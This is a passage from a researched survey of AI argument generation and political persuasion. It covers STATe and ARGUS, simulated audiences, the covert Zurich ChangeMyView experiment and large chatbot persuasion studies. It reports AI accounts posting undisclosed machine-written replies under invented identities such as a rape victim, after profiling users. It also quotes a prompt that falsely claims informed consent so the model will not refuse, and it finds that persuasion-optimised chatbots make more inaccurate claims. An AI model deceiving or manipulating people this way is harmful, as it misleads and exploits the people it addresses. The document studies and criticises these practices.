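The card collection raises a separate problem about the people whose arguments went into it. Roush and colleagues gathered more than 3.5 million documents from OpenCaseList, a website where debate teams publish their evidence so that opponents can prepare. Many are near-copies, and a version without them has 756,178 entries. The cards date from 2014 to 2022 and come from over 1,300 schools.

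The original release shortened debaters' names to two letters, but another column contained the names of the uploaded files, which often included the school and both debaters' full surnames. Other columns gave the state, the opponents, the judge and the round. In late May 2026, Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, removed the collection because it contained personal information. The collection returned at the end of July without 26 of its 45 columns.

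Roush and colleagues point out that all of this information was already public, but concede that putting it into one table created something new, since anyone could now connect a named student with a school, a tournament and the full text of the arguments used there. Someone screening job or visa applications might not know that such a table would be a poor guide to the student's beliefs. Debaters argue the side they are given and choose whatever is likely to win, so a teenager who read the card on capitalism and extinction may have had no objection to capitalism.

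Removing the columns hardly affected researchers, because argument mining uses the text and not the names. But it did not make the students fully anonymous. The same cards are still on OpenCaseList under their teams' names, so a search for matching text can show which team a card came from.

Another version of the collection is closer to what a campaign would want. Roush and colleagues used a language model to label 85,600 cards in 25 categories, including how well each argument would survive a reply, which side it helps and when in a debate to use it. They warn that human experts have not checked these labels at scale. The labels describe competitive debate, but someone could label arguments about a tax or a candidate in a similar way.

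### Five risks and no countermeasures

DeepDebater's developers discuss dual use, meaning that the same tool can serve helpful and harmful ends, and they expect intelligence agencies, armed forces and governments to take an interest. They describe five risks:

- Someone could combine the system with personal profiles and repeated testing to manipulate individuals, for example in their political or financial decisions.
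- An influence operation could flood forums with rebuttals that look well sourced and create a false impression of public agreement.
- Criminals could use its scripts and synthetic voices for fraud, impersonation or harassment.
- Long, adaptive conversations could undermine the consent of children or of adults with reduced capacity to decide.
- A system that aims to win could learn manipulative shortcuts, at the expense of accuracy and respect for people's choices.

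The passage contains no countermeasure to any of these risks, although other argument researchers set out conditions of use in their ethics statements. The developers have published all of DeepDebater's code, so other researchers can inspect the system and repeat the tests, which matters because the original tests were so small. But the developers can't withdraw the system from someone who misuses it. They could have released the code under a licence restricting political use, or withheld the parts that automate whole rounds, but a capable programmer could probably rebuild those parts with a current model.

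The two risks that bear most directly on politics are manipulation through personal profiles and the flooding of forums, and the evidence for the first is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information adds little to a chatbot's effect and that choosing among candidate replies adds more. DeepDebater has no component that learns from the reactions of real listeners, so an operator would have to build one. Flooding a forum requires much less, because the posts can make one side look more numerous than it is without persuading many readers. They could do this even if a moderator confirmed that every citation was genuine.

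## Systems that search for the argument most likely to work

DeepDebater's agents write one case and revise it. Other systems write many versions of an argument, score each one and keep the best. Such systems were still rare when Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues surveyed 83 papers on argument quality in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024). Nearly all the programs they found only assessed arguments. A few tried to improve them, including one that rewrote claims and ranked the results, and the team expected more to follow. By 2026, researchers had built systems that search through thousands of possible arguments for the highest-scoring ones.

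### Searching by theme and structure

The simplest way to search is to have a language model write a hundred arguments and pick the best, but a model given the same task repeatedly tends to write nearly the same thing. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, collected sets of eight answers to creative-writing prompts from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. On average, only about two of the eight differed in substance. Their system, STATe, raised this to between four and five by deciding in advance how the answers should differ.

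When STATe writes arguments, it varies the theme and the structure of each step. A theme might be harm to sea life or the failure of recycling. A structure is the way a step makes its point, such as giving an example or stating a consequence. The system has three parts:

- The controller picks which combinations of theme and structure to try next.
- The generator, a language model, writes a step for each combination. It receives a short note on the theme and the opening words of the sentence. If the structure is an example, the sentence already begins "For example", and the model has to continue from there.
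- The evaluator, also a language model, scores each partial argument, and the system drops the low scorers before it writes the next step.

At the end, the generator joins the steps into a finished argument and the evaluator scores that too.

In an invented example, the system must argue for a ban on single-use plastics. The controller can raise sea life as a consequence, existing bans as an example, or recycling as a contrast. The system uses each option once and keeps the best two partial arguments after each step.

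| Options used so far, in order | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sea life | 0.70 | kept |
| existing bans | 0.60 | kept |
| recycling | 0.40 | dropped |
| sea life, existing bans | 0.72 | kept |
| sea life, recycling | 0.65 | dropped |
| existing bans, sea life | 0.68 | dropped |
| existing bans, recycling | 0.80 | kept |
| sea life, existing bans, recycling | 0.74 | finished, second |
| existing bans, recycling, sea life | 0.85 | finished, best |

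The winning sequence starts with the weaker of the two surviving openings, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have missed it. The system wrote nine steps, while trying every order would have required fifteen. The difference is much larger in the real study, which had 100 combinations of theme and structure for each of three steps, or 100³ = 1,000,000 possible sequences.

The generator mostly followed the controller's choices. Bamberger and colleagues had another language model check 1,000 arguments for the plastics ban. It found the chosen structure in 99.7% of the individual steps, and the figure was 96.2% in the finished arguments. The chosen themes appeared less often, in 87.8% of steps. These results come from the strictest setting, in which the finished argument copies the steps almost word for word. When the generator could lightly rephrase the steps, only 67.1% of the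 structures remained. Vague themes also worked badly. The generator wrote about "justice and fairness" in only 2.7% of the steps where it was told to.

The method depends on fixing the opening words of a sentence, which the commercial services for GPT, Claude and Gemini generally don't allow. It works on open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor or stop political use.

### Learning which choices score well

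STATe records every choice the controller makes, so researchers can work out which choices go with high scores. For each of five topics, Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments and had a language model judge 50,000 random pairs. They turned the wins and losses into a score for each argument with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

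Here a and b are the two arguments' scores. If the scores are equal, each argument has a 50% chance. If one argument leads by one point, it has a 73% chance.

The researchers then fitted a regression, which predicts an argument's score by adding up a weight for each choice behind it:

predicted score = starting value + (length × its weight) + the weights of the choices made

The choices include the theme and structure at each position, how they were paired, and which ones followed which. In the plastics example, opening with existing bans might add 0.3, and moving directly to recycling might add another 0.2. The fitting method sets the weights of uninformative choices to zero.

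The researchers held back 40% of the arguments to test the regression. The regression explained between 73% and 80% of the variation in those arguments' scores, depending on the topic. Length alone explained 48% to 63%, since language models tend to rate longer texts higher. Adding which themes and structures appeared raised the figure to between 68% and 75%, and adding their order raised it by another 2 to 12 percentage points.

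The test was also easier than it sounds, because many of the held-back arguments came from the same searches as the arguments used for fitting and shared their opening steps. The weights are also only correlations. The controller picks each step based on the earlier ones, so a choice may score well because of what usually comes before it.

Even so, the regression was good enough to guide new writing. Bamberger and colleagues used it to rank the possible sequences for the plastics ban, took the top 50 that the system had never tried, and generated 250 arguments from them. In comparisons matched for length, these beat arguments from random untried sequences 78.7% of the time and the best 5% of the original arguments 68.0% of the time. The second result held only in the strict setting, and when the generator could rephrase or reorganise the steps, the new arguments won about a third of the time.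 The scores from one batch of arguments had still determined the content of the next, and nobody had to explain why the winning choices worked.

### Rated quality and changed minds

Language models produced all these scores. To test whether people would agree, Bamberger and colleagues asked 288 participants which argument was more persuasive in pairs supporting the plastics ban. The machine judge chose the same argument as the majority in 72% of 50 pairs. On average, 65% of participants chose the majority's argument, so the machine probably predicted the group's preference about as well as a typical participant did. This comparison is fairer than the researchers' own, which uses the 56% rate at which two people agreed, because a majority is easier to match than a single person. With only 50 pairs, the machine's true rate could plausibly lie between 58% and 83%, and the study covered one topic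 and one judge.

The participants' choices, like the ratings of Project Debater and DeepDebater, don't measure changes of opinion, since nobody asked the participants what they thought of a plastics ban before and after reading. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that measure belief. Their system also can't look anything up, so an invented success story about a ban might score as well as a true one.

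Some evidence suggests that an argument's quality ratings and its persuasiveness depend on different features. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, analysed short arguments that people had rated for use in a debate speech, and comments from ChangeMyView, a forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. When each feature was considered separately, personal stories and hedges such as "I think" were associated with lower ratings for the debate arguments but more success on the forum. A system optimised for ratings might therefore learn to remove features that make arguments more persuasive.

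The effects are small, however. Together, the features explained about 4% of the variation in ratings and an even smaller share of success on the forum. The two collections also differ in many ways. The debate arguments were limited to 36 words, and their writers were told to keep them impersonal. When Quensel and colleagues allowed for combinations of features, storytelling had a positive effect in both collections.

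### Writing for an audience's beliefs

STATe's scores come from a general judge, but a campaign usually wants to persuade particular people. Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, made an early attempt to tailor arguments to an audience by extending IBM's Project Debater. They used moral foundations theory, which explains people's moral judgements by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

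The user gave the program a topic, a side and a set of morals. It retrieved sentences from Project Debater's collection of news articles, and a classifier discarded those that expressed no moral or an unwanted one. Project Debater's software then turned the rest into an argument.

Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the resulting arguments on ten topics. Arguments built on care and fairness had the best average rank, 1.72, where 1 is the top and 3 the bottom. Arguments with no moral filter averaged 2.08, and those built on loyalty, authority and purity averaged 2.20. Conservatives liked the care and fairness arguments more than liberals did. Someone targeting conservatives by their supposed morals would expect the opposite.

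Alshomary and colleagues call these results preliminary because they had only six raters. The arguments meant for conservatives may also not have had a fair test, because the filter hardly changed the moral balance it was supposed to change. By the researchers' count, loyalty, authority and purity made up 66% of the moral passages in the filtered arguments and 68% in the unfiltered ones.

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) replaces the five fixed morals with a free-form description of the audience. (The argument mining tool called ARGUS is a different system.) A language model first lists what people on the opposing side probably believe and why, which emotions the subject stirs in them, and what they value. A planner then decides the order of the points, the objections to answer, and whether each point should rely mainly on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence. It also searches the web for supporting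 facts. After a writer has produced the text, an evaluator scores it and requests changes to the weakest aspects. The system keeps the earlier version if a revision scores lower.

In one published example, a language model must defend the claim that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. It predicts that sceptics see "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the finished argument defines the term before giving evidence.

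The model guesses the audience description from the proposition and an assumed opposing view, without data about any real person, so the result is closer to a stereotype than a profile. The description also seems to matter less than the rest of the system. When Hu removed one component at a time, losing the revision stage did the most damage, and losing the planner did more damage than losing the audience model. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' results on personalisation, although they measured real changes in opinion and Hu did not.

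Hu compared ARGUS with four simpler methods, including a single prompt. As judge, GPT-5.4 ranked ARGUS highest on all three datasets and with each of three underlying models. Three students who ranked arguments on 30 propositions also preferred it on average, though their rankings agreed only weakly (0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical). According to Hu, the students' comments suggest that storytelling and natural language count for more in human rankings than in machine rankings, and that complete structure and dense evidence count for less.

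In a more direct test of persuasion, GPT-5.4 played a sceptical reader and rated, from 1 to 10, how far each argument had shifted its stance. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, ARGUS averaged 7.75 and the single prompt 7.35. The only audience was a language model, and Hu leaves the comparison with human readers to future work. Hu nevertheless concludes that the system's gains "translate into genuine stance shifts in audiences".

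### Simulated audiences

Hu's sceptic is a simple form of simulated audience, in which language models answer as particular people or groups might. A campaign could describe different kinds of voters to a model and test thousands of messages on these simulated voters overnight. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people to train their reward model, but the campaign would not have to recruit anyone, so no participant could complain or tell a journalist. Bamberger and colleagues mention simulated audiences as one way to misuse their system.

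How well this would work depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) summarises recent evidence, most of it discouraging for the campaign. A review of more than 100 simulation studies found that models often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size and how responses vary between people. On a benchmark built from 20 datasets, the best models scored 40.80 out of 100 for matching the responses of groups. Models playing assigned characters were also worse at predicting reactions to posts than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

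Many of the errors make people look easier to influence than they are. Simulated readers exaggerate the effect of rewriting a headline, and simulated customers express half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. Simulated users also tend to resemble a single average person, who is more active and positive than records of actual behaviour show real users to be. These results mostly concern shoppers and online readers, and voters may be different, but a campaign that tests its arguments on simulated voters has good reason to expect them to work less well on real ones.

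Errors in simulated voters' reactions do the most damage when they differ between messages, and searching for the highest score makes this worse by favouring the messages the simulation overrates most. If simulated voters were equally too agreeable about every message, the error would do little harm because the best message would still rank first.

Suppose a campaign has 100 messages whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulation adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The message with the best simulated score will appear, on average, about 5.6 points better than a typical one. The share of that lead that is real is

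1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

so the message is really only about 1.1 points better. A perfect simulation would have found one about 2.5 points better. The campaign still gains something, and at very little cost, but much less than its software predicts.

Data from real people can correct some of these errors. The review of simulation studies discusses adjusting simulated results with human data from a setting similar to the one being studied. For a political campaign, that would mean testing at least some messages on actual voters.

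## The ChangeMyView forum, from research data to covert experiment

Simulated voters are a substitute for people who will report what persuaded them. Users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView have regularly reported this since 2013. They post an opinion, give their reasons in at least 500 characters and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains what changed. A delta comes from the person the reply was meant to persuade, unlike a score from an outside rater.

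Researchers began by downloading these discussions to study persuasion. About ten years later, one team was secretly posting machine-written arguments on the forum.

### Predicting which reply wins

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected about 20,600 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. They paired each winning reply with a losing one from the same discussion, choosing the loser whose vocabulary was most similar:

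similarity = words that appear in both replies ÷ words that appear in either

Both replies in a pair therefore address the same person and opinion, and they often make similar points, so they differ mostly in style.

The best predictor of a winning reply was how its wording compared with the original post's. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post, perhaps because new words bring new information, but matched it more closely in small words such as "the" and "of". They were also longer and calmer, and had more links. A model using only the wording comparison picked the winner in 65.1% of 807 new pairs, compared with about 60% for picking the longer reply and 50% for guessing. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes persuasion.

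They also tried to predict which posters were open to persuasion, an early form of rhetorical profiling. Posters who wrote "I" were more likely to change their minds than those who wrote "we". But their model scored only 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and human judges did no better than chance on a similar task.

The pairs became a standard test, and researchers also put the deltas to practical use. *Persua* (2022), for example, presents a writing aid that shows users examples of replies that won deltas and compares the strategies in those replies with the users' own.

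Language models have not clearly made the prediction easier. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's o3, and the best result was 64.5%. When given both replies together, the models tended to pick the second regardless of content, so the researchers had to score each reply separately.

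Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, report much higher accuracy. They had language models rate replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as how interesting, shareable and truthful each seemed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used the ratings to predict success. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 56.9% when its language model picked the winner directly. Apparent truthfulness was among the least useful ratings.

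Part of that jump may be an artefact. The language model saw both replies when it rated them, and Hoang and colleagues do not mention shuffling the order of the replies. If the winner always came first, any tendency to rate the first reply differently would have revealed which reply had won.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), OpenAI used ChangeMyView to test its models in early 2025 and has an agreement with Reddit to train models on the site's content. In the test, models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters compared them with replies by forum users. The original posters never received the models' replies, so the test measured how persuasive the arguments looked to third parties.

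### The Zurich experiment

A team linked to the University of Zurich wanted to know what the posters themselves would do. Its unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argues that paid volunteers who know they are in a study may not behave as people do in real discussions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts without disclosing that a machine had written the comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments, which probably includes follow-up replies.

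Software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the language models received only the post.
- **Personalised:** they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another model had inferred them.
- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had won deltas.

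In each condition, the software wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same generate-and-select method openly, but the people who received these replies did not know they were in an experiment.

A model profiled the poster from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces a prompt that instructs the model to infer location from regional slang, age from mentions of college or retirement, and political orientation from clues such as the opinions people expressed and the political forums they visited. The prompt also falsely states that the users had given informed consent, probably to keep the model from refusing the task.

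The model searched for personal clues without separating claims from premises, so the profiling did not require argument mining. The inference about politics comes closest to rhetorical profiling. The draft does not report how accurate any of the inferences were.

The accounts also used invented identities. The forum's moderators list several in their announcement, *META* (2025), in the AI Incident Database: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so they would have approved the comments that used these identities.

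### What the success rates can support

The draft gives the share of comments that earned a delta:

| | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The human baseline covers direct replies to a post and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion below the reply. This slightly inflates the human score, because the delta may have gone to someone else's later comment. But the baseline averages over everyone who replied, including people who wrote one hurried comment, while each machine reply was selected over 15 others. The draft also compares the machines with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, and the personalised condition did better than about 99% of them.

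The researchers randomised posts only among the three machine conditions, so the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among machines. People choose which posts to answer and when. Timing matters, since Tan and colleagues found that the first two challengers in a busy discussion were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. According to the draft, the results hold after adjusting for response time, but the draft does not include the analysis.

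Deletions are another problem. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061, so they discarded 55% of the sample. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the machines look too successful. A worst case helps to bound the error. With three groups of about equal size, the rates in the table imply roughly 70 successes. If none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta, the overall rate would be

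70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

That is less than half the average rate in the remaining posts, but still more than twice the human baseline. Deletions alone therefore probably don't explain the machines' higher rate, though they could account for much of the difference.

Personalised replies had an advantage of only 1.2 percentage points over generic ones. With about 160 posts in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +9.5 points, so the experiment provides no evidence that personalisation helped, though it could have missed a moderate benefit. Personal information has also added little in controlled experiments.

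Training a model on the forum's winning comments did not help either, and its "community-aligned" replies did clearly worse than the generic ones. But the generic replies came from three models and the community-aligned replies from only one, so the extra training may not explain the difference.

The invented identities make it harder to tell what persuaded people. Quensel and colleagues found that personal stories are associated with success on this forum, and a machine can invent a story to suit any argument. The draft does not separate replies that used false testimony from those that relied on reasons. No reader could have checked an anonymous stranger's account of being raped, so a delta won with such an account is better evidence of successful deception than of a superior argument.

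The forum is also an unusually favourable place to persuade people, because they come to hear objections. In Kalla's (2026) field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks and hardly changed them. A delta also records only what someone was willing to acknowledge that day, and nobody checked later whether the change lasted. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the researchers for not controlling for other bots and trolls on the forum.

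Outside researchers can't settle these questions, because the team withheld the final results from publication and stopped using the data. The draft was written before the experiment ended. Its rates are a reason to take covert persuasion on forums seriously, but they are too uncertain to show how much more persuasive machines are than people.

### Who answered for it

The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content, and the moderators say they would have refused permission if asked. They learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025, filed a complaint with the university, and then told users in late April. They asked for an apology, for stricter oversight and for the study not to be published. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values-based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

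At first the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study as too important not to do. They argued that disclosure would have made it unfeasible. After the public reaction they promised not to publish the study and offered a "full and deeply felt apology", as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. In their draft, the researchers wrote that no user ever suggested the comments came from AI, and they warned that bots could blend into online communities. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Reddit's systems did not detect them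 in time to prevent the experiment.

The university's position shifted. Its ethics committee reviewed the proposal in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging", and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the commission issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but it also described the risks as minimal and opposed suppressing the results. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. The draft still cites the university's approval. An ethics review is a weak safeguard if researchers can ignore its advice and the institution can deny responsibility for the study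 once they leave.

The university promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case. Reddit has since expanded its defences and now uses language models to look for fake accounts, according to Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* (2026). But it asks users to prove they are human only when it suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). An account that avoids suspicion can still post machine-written arguments.

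### What the users had agreed to

The experiment relied on two kinds of data from ChangeMyView's users. The researchers trained the community-aligned model on comments that had earned deltas, and built profiles from users' posting histories. Users had awarded the deltas to acknowledge good arguments, and had often written their other posts for entirely different audiences. They had not agreed, by doing either, to help a machine persuade them or anyone else.

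Earlier studies raise a milder version of this problem. Tan and colleagues do not discuss consent. Hoang and colleagues assume that the earlier researchers met ethical standards and refer readers to them for details. They also warn that methods like theirs could help someone manipulate public opinion. Such omissions are common, and Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board".

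The moderators object to researchers intervening in the forum, but they are happy to help those who ask first. They contrast the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's test, which used a downloaded copy of the forum. The distinction is partly sound, since nobody in OpenAI's test received a false story from a supposed rape survivor, but using downloaded posts does not solve the problem of consent. A user who argued on the forum in 2014 could not have foreseen that a delta might one day be used to train a persuasive chatbot, and deleting the post would not remove it from copies that researchers already had.

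The Coalition for Independent Technology Research calls the Zurich study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), which is also in the AI Incident Database. The coalition thinks companies are probably running many more such experiments with less oversight, and it wants regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public, whoever conducts them.

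People can consent to a study without knowing every detail. Swissinfo describes misinformation research in which participants know they are taking part but learn the exact purpose only afterwards. The Zurich team could have recruited forum users willing to receive some machine-written replies without knowing which ones. This would have avoided labelling each comment as AI, which the researchers rightly said would have changed what they were measuring. However, the sample would have been smaller and less typical, and invented personal accounts in a public thread would still have reached readers who had not enrolled.

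## Controlled experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

The Zurich team worried that people who know they are in a study may not behave naturally. Most researchers who run experiments on chatbot persuasion accept that risk so that they can get participants' consent and measure results better.

The largest set of such experiments is the Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated a few statements about a political issue, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated the same statements again. The models argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right.

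People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ended up 6.1 points closer to its position than the control group. Those who talked with GPT-4o instead ended up another 2.9 points closer.

### Size, training, prompts and personal data

The "levers" in the study's title are the choices an operator can make to increase a chatbot's effect. The gains below are in points on the 100-point agreement scale.

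| Lever | Effect without it | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Reward model, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size has diminishing returns. The researchers' estimate is

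gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

so a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed only the post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. It has not disclosed what the change was.

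Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies worked much better, especially for a small version of Meta's Llama, whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. This increase matches the gain of up to 51% that the study reports for post-training, and made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

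Many small models can run on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's commercial service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. An operator copying this method would need similar data and either OpenAI's cooperation or an open substitute, so low running costs don't make the system cheap to build.

Prompting requires almost no resources. The researchers compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific ones. The most effective instruction told the model to provide many facts and much evidence. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques well regarded by political scientists, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing fits an argument to the listener's values, as Alshomary and colleagues' program tried to do. Deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

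Personalisation had a small effect, adding no more than one point whichever method the researchers used. They put participants' own explanations into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with details such as age, education and party, and gave the reward model those details when it chose replies.

To estimate how far an operator could shift opinion by using every method at once, the researchers predicted which combinations would be most persuasive and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. These conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Across all conditions, the averages were 9.4 and 15.2 points.

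### Counting and checking the claims

The researchers also used argument technology to analyse what the chatbots had written. GPT-4o extracted every checkable statement from the messages, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, with a brief justification and links to any sources. The researchers counted statements rated above 50 as accurate.

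This is simpler than full argument mining because the software does not work out which statements support which. Full argument mining would classify many of the statements as premises, but in these studies they all count as claims. Claim density is the number of claims in a conversation.

Two professional fact-checkers repeated the software's work on 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. These correlations are good, but probably higher than a random sample would have given, because the researchers chose messages that covered the whole range from few claims to many and from false to true. All 198 messages also came from a single model.

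Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the methods that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy:

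- The information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.
- The reward model lowered accuracy in the open models by 2.2 percentage points.
- The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across the whole study, they averaged 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. This works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, compared with a study average of about one.

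The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the falsehoods appear because a chatbot under pressure to supply facts will "run out of good ones". An operator could therefore spread a lot of misinformation unintentionally by optimising a chatbot for persuasion.

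### Voters in three elections

The Levers study tested whether chatbots could change opinions on policies. Opinions of candidates may be harder to change, because voters often have strong party loyalties. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek, Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change those opinions too.

About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

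*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, found shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also describes an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects exceeded 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the Trump and Harris experiment because most voters already knew a lot about both candidates, but the experiments did not test this.

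Rand said about one in 25 US participants changed how they planned to vote, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. About a third of the US effect remained after a month.

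Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite the instruction to be factual. Politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed this pattern. Two campaigns could therefore give the same model this same instruction and mislead voters to different degrees.

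### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in earlier US elections. Such comparisons are risky because the advertisements had different audiences and researchers measured their effects differently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, from March 2026, compares chatbots with an advertisement in the same experiment.

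Two experiments, in August and November 2025, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with a total of 19,145 participants. The main measure was the share of people who supported a position, so the results are not on the same scale as those of the Levers study. Chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

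The other issue was a $15 minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against in the first experiment. They increased opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to use an adjusted figure from an earlier study. That study had found no clear difference between a chatbot and campaign videos, so newer models may have become more persuasive than the videos.

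Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least. But the best instruction from the Levers study did not work equally well for every model. The second experiment's results, in percentage points of support, were:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
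| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

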